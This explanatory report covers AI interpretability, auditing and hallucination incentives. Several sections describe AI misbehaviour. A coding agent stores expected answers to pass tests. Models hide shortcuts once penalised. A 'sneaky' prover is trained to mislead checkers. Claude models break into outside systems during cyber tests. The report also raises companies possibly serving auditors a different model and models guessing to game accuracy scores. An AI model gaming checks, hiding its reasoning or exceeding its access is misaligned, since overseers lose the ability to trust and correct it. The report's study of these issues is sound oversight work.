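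A person can also understand a readable model and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, since an equally accurate model may rely on different features. Breiman found that removing 2 or 3 per cent of the training cases could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same error. An earlier analysis of the hepatitis data had singled out four variables as important. When statisticians repeated the analysis on 500 resampled versions of the data, none of the four appeared in more than 60 per cent of the results.

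Here readability conflicts with stability more than with accuracy. Averaging many models makes predictions steadier and often more accurate, but the result is no longer a single short model that people can read. Rudin regards the instability of trees as an advantage, because experts can choose from several accurate trees the one that makes most sense to them. That helps a developer who builds a model once, but is less helpful to a bank that retrains every month and must explain to customers why the rules have changed.

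### Where the argument stops

Rudin limits her argument to noisy problems with meaningful features. The correct label for a photograph of a chair is always "chair", so a model that ignores a detail needed to recognise the chair loses all the accuracy that detail would have added. In her 2025 essay, Rudin says this is why complex neural networks dominate vision and language, but that they have made little difference on noisy tabular data.

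Breiman's results partly fit this distinction. The forest had its largest advantages on tasks such as letters and digits, where the right answer is rarely in doubt, and its smallest on diabetes, where patients with the same measurements can have different outcomes. The glass results fit less well. Each piece of glass has a definite type, yet both methods made many errors, probably because there were only 214 examples of six types. A high error rate therefore does not prove that a problem is noisy, and a complex model might still gain an advantage with more data or better features.

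Not all noise-free problems need complex models. If the classes are far apart, many different models can separate them. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* gives handwritten digits as an example, although Breiman's single tree misread 17.1 per cent of the digits in a similar collection. The paper favours readable models but allows exceptions, such as systems that find lesions in medical images with perfect accuracy. The philosopher Alex John London defends opaque medical tools more broadly, as long as they are accurate.

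Even a short model may not be readable when its inputs are images or sound. A rule based on whether the 137th pixel is dark means nothing to a person. The rules have to use meaningful features instead, and in modern systems a neural network builds those features. Making such a system readable therefore means changing the network itself.

### Large networks built to be readable

One approach is to have the network explain its answers by comparison with examples. Rudin describes image classifiers that learn typical parts of each class, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and classify a new photograph by how closely its parts resemble them. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. But the network also learns how to measure resemblance, so a birdwatcher can see which two patches it matched, but not always why they counted as similar.

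Concept bottleneck models use named features instead. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh and colleagues trained a network to predict concepts that people had chosen, such as a bird's wing colour, and then to identify the species from those concepts alone. It was right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 82.5 per cent for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, where the concepts included bone spurs, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. A doctor who sees that the model has wrongly detected a spur can correct that concept and get a new prediction.

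The bottleneck requires people to label the concepts in the training data, which can be expensive. It also works as intended only if the concept scores mean what their names suggest. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that a score between 0 and 1 can carry extra information that the second stage uses to improve its answer. Some of these models' accuracy may therefore come from information the reader cannot see.

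Researchers have since adapted the idea to language models. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, presented in 2025, reported accuracy close to that of ordinary models, and sometimes higher, at sorting texts into categories. Writing text is harder, since a fixed list of concepts has to cover whatever the model might say. In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, or adjustable numbers, that routes its predictions through a layer of concepts. The company's chief executive said that the model achieved about 90 per cent of the capability of existing models with less training data. That figure suggests a moderate loss at this size, but it does not show how large the loss would be in a model as large as the leading ones.

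OpenAI tried to simplify the computation itself. In an ordinary language model, each neuron, a small unit of computation, connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues trained small models in which nearly all the connections had a weight of zero. They removed everything a model did not need for a particular task and examined what was left.

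In one task, the model had to close quoted text in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark, and the researchers could follow the whole computation. One part of the network detects that a quotation has begun, another registers whether the mark was single or double, and a later step copies the type from that opening mark. Across the tasks, the parts that remained were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss on general text.

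The main drawback of the sparse models was that they needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of equal ability. A company with a fixed budget would therefore get a much less capable model. Larger sparse models offered a better combination of ability and readability, so the trade-off can improve, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Leading language models are thousands of times larger.

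### Whether ordinary networks are already partly readable

These redesigns respond to a common belief that the neurons of ordinary networks are unreadable because each mixes several unrelated concepts. Two publications from late 2026 challenge this belief. In "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic researchers reported in "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

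If these findings hold for other models, developers could get some readability without losing any accuracy, because they would be studying the network they already have. But knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't fully explain an answer. In the quotation-mark example, researchers could explain the result because only a few parts were involved and they could trace every connection. In an ordinary network, thousands of neurons may contribute to one word, and a person who could label each of them would still have to work out how they combine. Readable neurons therefore weaken the case for giving up accuracy to separate concepts, but not the case for making the connections between neurons sparse.

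## What does it cost to let others check a system?

Even if nobody can follow a program's computation, a hospital can test the program on its own patients, and a regulator can search records of past decisions. Most checks leave accuracy unchanged because they examine a system without altering it, but they take time and money and may expose trade secrets or private data. Developers give up accuracy mainly when they train a model to write answers that others can verify. In an OpenAI experiment, a model trained this way gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained for correct answers alone.

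### What each kind of evidence can establish

What an auditor needs depends on the question, and every kind of evidence leaves something open.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs on chosen inputs | How the system responds to those inputs | Rare failures, and behaviour that differs outside the test | Computing time, and secrecy of the test questions |
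| Written reasoning | Mistakes and shortcuts that appear in the text | Anything the text omits | Less freedom to train the reasoning |
| Logs | What the system did in recorded use | Events that nobody recorded or found | Storage, searching, and users' privacy |
| Repeatable runs | Whether a given version produces a disputed answer | Whether the answer was right | Slower servers |
| Training records | Which data and rewards shaped the model | What the model learned from them | Trade secrets and personal data |
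| Internals | How the model responds to stronger attacks and further training, and which parts affect an answer | A full explanation of a large network | Risk of theft |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, which lets an auditor choose inputs and see only the outputs. Black-box tests work on any type of model and can cover situations that have not come up yet. Black-box access also carries fewer risks for the developer than stronger forms of access.

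Testing outputs is a slow way to find rare failures. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 conversation out of 1,000, an auditor who tries 3,000 typical conversations still has a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failure (0.999^3000). If the failure occurs once in a million conversations, the auditor needs about three million conversations for the same chance of catching it.

Black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice only if the system treats an auditor like any other user, although the paper also describes the match as guaranteed without this condition. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars ran differently during emissions tests than on the road. An AI company could similarly send an auditor's requests to a more careful model than the one its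 customers use.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's outputs. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which change to an input is most likely to cause a failure, instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether an ability the developer tried to remove comes back. Training data, documentation and the developer's own test results help the auditor decide what to look for. But anyone who copies the weights has copied the product, so developers have a good reason to limit access to them.

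### Many objectives can explain the same behaviour

Even a large collection of outputs may not reveal which objective a model has learned. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, try to infer the objective by comparing a model's replies with those of the same model before alignment training. They assume that a reply's value is a weighted sum of features of its text, and that

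chance that the new reply is the preferred one = σ(α × (value of new reply − value of old reply))

Here σ converts any number into a probability, and α is a fixed constant. The method looks for weights that make the observed preferences likely.

If every new reply is both politer and shorter than the old one, a high weight on politeness and a high weight on brevity explain the data equally well. Only replies that are politer or shorter, but not both, can distinguish these explanations. The method therefore reports a range of plausible weights, which narrows as informative comparisons accumulate.

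As a check, the researchers trained the original model on the objective they had inferred. Toxic output fell about as much as when they used the true objective. This was a favourable test because they had chosen the true objective and had both versions of the model, while an outside auditor often has only the version on sale.

### Finding the important logs

Logs cover real situations that no auditor would have thought to test, but somebody has to find the few records that matter. In 2026 Anthropic searched for cases where its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

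According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff noticed these in August while assembling files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident among them.

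Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

One person spending a minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years. Developers therefore have little choice but to search logs of this size with a model, and the result is only as reliable as that model. Preparing files for an outsider also exposed a gap in the company's first search. Most of these transcripts came from tests and training. Logs of customers' conversations would raise greater privacy concerns.

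### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text takes little effort to read and can be very informative. For instance, it may show that a coding agent passed a test by storing the expected answers instead of solving the problem. But a model can reach an answer in ways that do not appear in the text. In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that accidentally penalising the shortcuts a model disclosed in its reasoning had mostly made the model disclose them less.

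A developer who wants to keep this evidence therefore has to be cautious about rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. That makes it harder to improve the reasoning in other ways, such as by training the model to explain itself clearly.

### The accuracy lost to checkable solutions

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures how much accuracy a model loses when its developers train it to write solutions that others can check. The researchers, then at OpenAI, used GPT-4-family models and grade-school word problems. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The model has to work out that the father is 45.

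Researchers first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training the solutions became largely unintelligible, although they still ended in the right answer.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) tested whether people could check a model's work by giving 75 paid judges 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. Half the solutions they saw were correct. The judges made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from heavily trained models as on solutions from less heavily trained ones.

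The researchers then tried a training method with two models. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much weaker one, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that do.

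The misleading solutions go into the verifier's next set of examples, so the same trick stops working and the prover has to find another.

For each problem, the prover writes several solutions, and the researchers subtract the average score from each solution's score. A solution that scores below average gets a reward of −1, whether or not it is correct. A solution that scores 0.8 above average gets 0.8 if it fits the prover's role and −0.8 if it does not. Correct solutions fit the helpful role and incorrect ones the sneaky role.

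The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness ahead of convincingness, but the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect the two roles developed different writing styles, which the verifier could learn to recognise instead of checking the mathematics.

| Training | Model's accuracy | Success of time-limited judges |
|---|---|---|
| Light training on human-written mathematics (starting point) | Lowest | High |
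| Reward for correct answers only | Highest | Much lower |
| Reward for solutions the verifier can check | About halfway between | As high as at the starting point |

Researchers use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy lost by making a model's solutions easy to check. To take invented figures, if training for correctness alone raised a model's accuracy from 60 to 90 per cent, training that also made its solutions easy to check would raise it to about 75 per cent, a tax of about 15 percentage points.

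The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked similarly for verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. A verifier with only a ten-thousandth of it made training unstable and produced weak provers. With a verifier as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to read, perhaps because the prover could easily predict the verifier's mistakes. The researchers did not tune every setting thoroughly, so better settings might have helped at either extreme.

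Training for checkability also produces a model skilled at misleading people. In a pilot study, judges became worse at spotting the sneaky role's errors as the model's training went on. The evidence is weak because there were only ten judges, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

### Why the legibility tax may be smaller in practice

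The experiment used one set of fairly easy problems, all with known answers. Judges had 45 seconds, and might cope better with an awkward solution if they had ten minutes. The figure of one half is therefore a poor guide to other tasks, and there are reasons to think the unavoidable loss is smaller.

In the experiment, people checked the same text in which the model worked out its answer. Kirchner and colleagues point out that a developer could instead let one model reason in whatever way works best and train another to turn the result into a clear proof. This would also avoid putting pressure on the original reasoning. They warn that such pressure could encourage a model to hide its intentions.

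A 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, first trains a solver for correctness alone, then trains a "translator" to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a weaker system can check. The solver stays fixed while the translator learns, so the solver loses no accuracy. However, a user who accepts only checked answers still loses any correct solution that the translator can't make checkable without changing the answer. If the translator succeeds for 95 of every 100 correct solutions, that user loses the other five.

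A translated solution can show that an answer is right without showing how the model found it. That is usually enough for a mathematics problem, but not for a rejected loan applicant who wants to know whether her postcode influenced the decision, because a translator could write a persuasive justification that never mentions the postcode.

### An outside audit of a company's risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how access affects what an outside auditor can conclude. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

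METR relied only on the internal version of the report and describes its review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but kept its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The report's internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

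METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A clean result is informative only if a dangerous model would probably have failed the tests. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model passes 95 per cent of the time. A clean result lowers the chance of danger to about 1 per cent if a dangerous model would pass 10 per cent of the time, but only to about 9 per cent if it would pass 80 per cent of the time.

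Anthropic says a dangerous model might pass testing because its models may have stronger hidden abilities, or may detect tests more often, than the company believes. More tests of the same kind would do little to resolve either doubt.

About two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had much more access for this review, which drew on a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

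The terms of publication had also improved. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether the findings depended significantly on it. In a related assessment of how fast its research was accelerating, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers advance faster. Readers of that assessment know that this evidence exists, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it because they cannot see it.

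Outside review can also improve a developer's argument. In May, METR (2026) found that the automated research section of Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and raises the question of how to make the results useful. METR's experience suggests that the amount of access matters, but so does the right to report what a company removed.

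### Tests that neither side can see

An outside test usually requires one side to trust the other with something valuable. If a developer hands over its model, the evaluator could leak it. If the evaluator sends its questions to the developer, the developer could train future models on them, and high scores would then be weak evidence of ability.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a way to avoid this choice. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets. The evaluators were AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the evaluators' prompts or the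 model's responses.

The tests ran in a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot normally read. Typically, the enclave first issues a signed statement identifying the software inside it. Both sides check this statement, then send their encrypted material. The enclave decrypts the model and the questions, runs the test, and releases only the results both sides have agreed to share.

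An enclave runs the model's ordinary computation, so it should slow the model much less than a method that has to prove each step mathematically. Much of the burden comes from needing special hardware and agreeing on software that both sides trust. A flaw in either the hardware or the software could still expose the secrets.

The evaluators also had only black-box access, so they could miss rare or hidden failures, as in any test of outputs. A good result may not apply to the product unless someone confirms that the model in the enclave is the one the company sells. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks*), a small model from an older generation, so it does not establish how well the method would work for the largest systems.

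### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything more. A bank could use one to show that its approved model had refused an applicant. It would first publish a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model. Nobody could work out the model's weights from the fingerprint, but a mismatch would show if the bank later swapped in another model.

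For a disputed decision, the bank then proves that it knows a secret w for which

C(x, w) = y

Here x is the applicant's data, y is the decision, w is the set of weights behind the fingerprint, and C is the model's computation. The software rewrites C as a long series of additions and multiplications on whole numbers, taking remainders after division by a large prime. Some steps in a neural network, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, do not fit this form. For these, the proof shows that each input-output pair appears in a table prepared beforehand.

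The auditor can check the calculation without repeating all of it. Many systems encode it as a polynomial, an expression such as 3x² + 2x + 1, and check its value at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree on at most d points. If d is a million and there are about 10^76 possible points, a false polynomial matches the true one at a random point with probability at most about 1 in 10^70.

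Most of the overhead comes from producing the proof. Scaramuzza and colleagues built a framework for managing such proofs and found that the framework's own overhead was stable and became negligible as the models grew. They describe another method, Priveri, as needing substantially less computation per token than a full proof, but it still takes about 22 seconds per token on a language model with seven billion weights, so a 200-token answer would take more than an hour.

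An operator can do less work by proving only a random sample of its answers. In a system called IMMACULATE, the operator commits to all its answers but produces full proofs for only some of them. Sampling detects widespread cheating well but gives any particular person little protection. Suppose a company answers a million requests and has to prove a random 1 per cent of its answers. If it secretly uses a cheaper model for 10,000 of the requests, the sample will almost certainly include some of the substituted answers. If it substitutes only 50 answers, perhaps for customers it wants to treat differently, the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 39 per cent.

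Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs best suit audits on demand, where an auditor asks about particular decisions. A bank could spend an hour proving one disputed refusal, but it could not do so for every decision it makes.

A proof also covers only the statement someone chose to prove. The bank's proof would show that the approved model refused the applicant given the data entered, but not that the data were true, that the model was accurate, or that the refusal was lawful. An auditor could ask for further proofs, for example that the model's approval rates for two groups on a fixed set of cases differ by less than a stated amount. But someone would still have to choose the cases and decide how large a difference is acceptable.

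## Does rewarding correct answers teach a model to guess?

When a language model does not know an answer, it often makes up a plausible one, which researchers call a hallucination. Users would usually be better off if it abstained, for example by replying "I don't know". But most tests, and much of the training that resembles them, score an abstention the same as a wrong answer, and models trained this way almost stop abstaining. In experiments on fairly small open models, changing the reward restored abstention, and accuracy fell by anywhere from almost nothing to about ten percentage points.

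### Why a guess beats a blank

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students sitting an exam that doesn't deduct marks for mistakes. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing. If a model's best guess has a chance p of being right, then

expected score for guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score for abstaining = 0

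Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and its expected score is higher whenever p is above zero. If a tester asks for the birthdays of 3,650 strangers, a model that names a random date each time will get about 10 right and state about 3,640 false birthdays, yet it will outscore a model that always answers "I don't know". A search engine does not remove this incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

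Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its instructions to graders suggest that an abstention may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

The arithmetic does not prove that tests cause hallucinations. The researchers argue that developers use test scores to decide which data, methods and models to keep. Guessing also begins before anyone rewards a model for correct answers, in the first stage of training, when it learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that for arbitrary facts, the share a model gets wrong after this stage should be at least about the share that appears only once in the text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Later training could remove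 these guesses, but an exam-style reward does not discourage them.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24 per cent of questions, wrong on 75 per cent, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22 per cent, wrong on 26 per cent, and abstained on 52 per cent. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model first, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

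A later experiment suggests that o4-mini led because it guessed more often. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison and measured accuracy of 20.6 per cent for o4-mini and 16.0 per cent for GPT-5-mini. They then told both models to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8 per cent, compared with 20.2 per cent for o4-mini, but its error rate also rose, from 20.8 to 76.7 per cent.

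### When an answer is worth the risk

A test can discourage guessing by deducting points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs λ. A model with a chance p of being right can then expect

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

from answering. This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With no penalty for errors (λ = 0), the threshold is 0, so any guess is worthwhile. If an error loses as many points as a correct answer gains (λ = 1), the model should answer only when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. With λ = 3, the threshold is 75 per cent.

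A hypothetical test of 100 questions shows how the penalty changes the best policy. The model has a 95 per cent chance of being right on each of 40 questions, a 70 per cent chance on each of another 30, and a 20 per cent chance on each of the remaining 30.

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Score if λ = 0 | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 65 | 35 | 65 | 30 | −40 |
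| The 70 likeliest to be right | 59 | 11 | 59 | 48 | 26 |
| The 40 likeliest to be right | 38 | 2 | 38 | 36 | 32 |

Each policy has the highest score under one of the penalties. Accuracy, the λ = 0 column, always favours answering everything.

Researchers show these options on a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the example, risk is 5 per cent at 40 per cent coverage, about 16 per cent at 70 per cent coverage, and 35 per cent at full coverage. Moving to lower coverage on this curve gives fewer but more reliable answers. Training can also improve a model without reducing coverage, by lowering the whole curve so that the model makes fewer errors at the same coverage. If a model's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right, its curve is flat, and abstaining more often removes the same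 proportion of right and wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty for errors in each test question, so that a model can guess in an exam and hold back elsewhere. They tried this with a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which a model answers a question twice and abstains if the two answers conflict. On ordinary SimpleQA questions, the method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71 to 61 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions included a one-point penalty for errors, the same method raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. The three other leading models they tested showed the same pattern.

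The method also helped slightly when the question stated that errors carried no penalty, but for that case the researchers had changed it to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. The researchers acknowledge that in ordinary use, people rarely tell a chatbot how much a mistake would matter to them.

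### Current scores when errors count

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so λ = 1. When the test appeared in 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. The company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the 54-point difference.

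Claude Fable 5.2 also has the highest accuracy, at 79 per cent. Together, the two figures imply that it answers about 12 per cent of questions wrongly and abstains or answers partially on about 9 per cent. Wrong answers therefore make up more than half of the responses that are not correct, a share that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent.

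Which model is preferable depends on how much errors matter. Suppose, for illustration, that Gemini 4 Carbon answered 60 per cent of questions correctly. With its hallucination rate of 4 per cent, it would answer 1.6 per cent of all questions wrongly. If each error deducted one point, it would score 58 to Claude Fable 5.2's 67. If each error deducted three points, it would score 55 to Claude Fable 5.2's 43. The hallucination rate alone is no better a guide than accuracy alone. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8 per cent, but it is a tiny model that abstains on nearly every question it cannot answer and probably answers few questions correctly.

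### Training for correct answers and the loss of abstention

The best evidence that rewards affect guessing comes from experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Developers use this method to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming, typically giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

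Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights before and after reinforcement finetuning. They used questions with no answer, including mathematics problems with essential information removed. In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The original problem says the list starts at 1, so the erased number must be 7. Without that starting point, many answers are possible, but a trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

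Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30 per cent of one set of unanswerable problems before training and 8 per cent after. Most of the other abstention rates after training were close to zero. The models had rarely abstained before training either, so the reward made an existing problem worse.

*AbstentionBench* (2025), which tested 20 language models on questions they should decline to answer, found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average. Models can also guess when they call tools. *The Reasoning Trap*, by Yin and colleagues, gave models tasks for which no suitable tool was available. Reinforcement learning for reasoning made the models more likely to call a nonexistent or unsuitable tool, even when they were trained only on mathematics.

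Shi and colleagues restored much of the lost tendency to abstain by replacing 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding the model for abstaining on those. Qwen2.5-7B then abstained on 81 per cent of the unanswerable problems in a separate test, up from 1 per cent with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell from 90 to 88 per cent on grade-school problems and from 55 to 47 per cent on a harder competition test, though that had only 40 questions. When half the training problems were unanswerable, its average accuracy across all the answerable tests fell by about 10 points.

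Some of this loss may come from faulty training data. The researchers used another model to rewrite the problems to make them unanswerable, but only about 87 per cent of those they checked were, so training also rewarded abstaining on some solvable problems. The method's effect outside mathematics is hard to judge because all the tests with answerable questions were in mathematics. The retrained Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 94 per cent of unanswerable factual questions, but it may have learned to decline factual questions whether or not it knew the answer.

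### Three rewards instead of two

Developers can also keep the same questions but score abstentions differently from errors. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 50 per cent. The paper compares this with a two-valued reward that gives −1 for both errors and abstentions. The results are averages over four tests of factual knowledge for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with access to retrieved documents.

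| Training | Right (per cent) | Wrong (per cent) | Abstained (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Two-valued reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Three-valued reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

The two-valued reward produced the most accurate model and almost eliminated abstention. With the three-valued reward, the model answered 7.8 per cent fewer of the questions correctly but 28.9 per cent fewer incorrectly. The three-valued reward is therefore better for anyone who thinks an error does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good (7.8/28.9 = 0.27). That probably includes most people who ask about medicine or law, but not someone playing a quiz with no penalty for mistakes.

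The three-valued reward works because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same question. If some attempts are wrong and the rest are abstentions, the abstentions score higher, whereas under the two-valued reward they all score the same. If at least one attempt is correct, it scores higher than abstaining. The model therefore learns to abstain mainly on questions that it keeps getting wrong.

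Training can also make a model abstain too often. Wei and colleagues tested an earlier method, R-Tuning, in which developers identify questions a model never gets right and train it to answer them with "I don't know". After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on about 96 per cent of difficult questions that require several facts when it had no retrieved documents. It answered 1.4 per cent of the questions correctly, down from 7.9 per cent before training.

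Large penalties can have the same effect in reinforcement learning. If a model is right 30 per cent of the time and loses 9 points for each error, answering everything earns −6 points per question on average, so abstaining on everything scores much better. GRPO may then be unable to correct the problem, because if all of a model's attempts are abstentions, they earn the same reward and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

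### Paying for honest confidence

A model can be more useful if it gives an answer and says how likely it is to be right. This requires calibration, meaning that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this with a method called RLCR. The model states an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

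reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. A wrong answer given with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer given with no confidence earns 0.

It might seem that a model could do well by giving answers that are certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence, since its confidence would then be perfectly accurate. To see why this does not pay, suppose the answer has a true chance p of being right. The average reward is

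p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the average reward is highest when q = p, which removes the last term and leaves p². Because p² rises with p, the model also gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so the reward favours both accuracy and calibration. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right earns 0.64 on average if the model reports 80 per cent, and 0.60 if it reports 100 per cent. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

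Not every penalty for inaccurate forecasts has this property. The logarithmic score is another standard choice, and with it the average reward for an honest report is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, this is about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence still scores 0. The deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever the model's best answer is less than about 65 per cent likely to be right. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty never exceeds 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty has no limit.

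Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. They also tested the models on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy (per cent) | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tests (per cent) | Calibration error on other tests |
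|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

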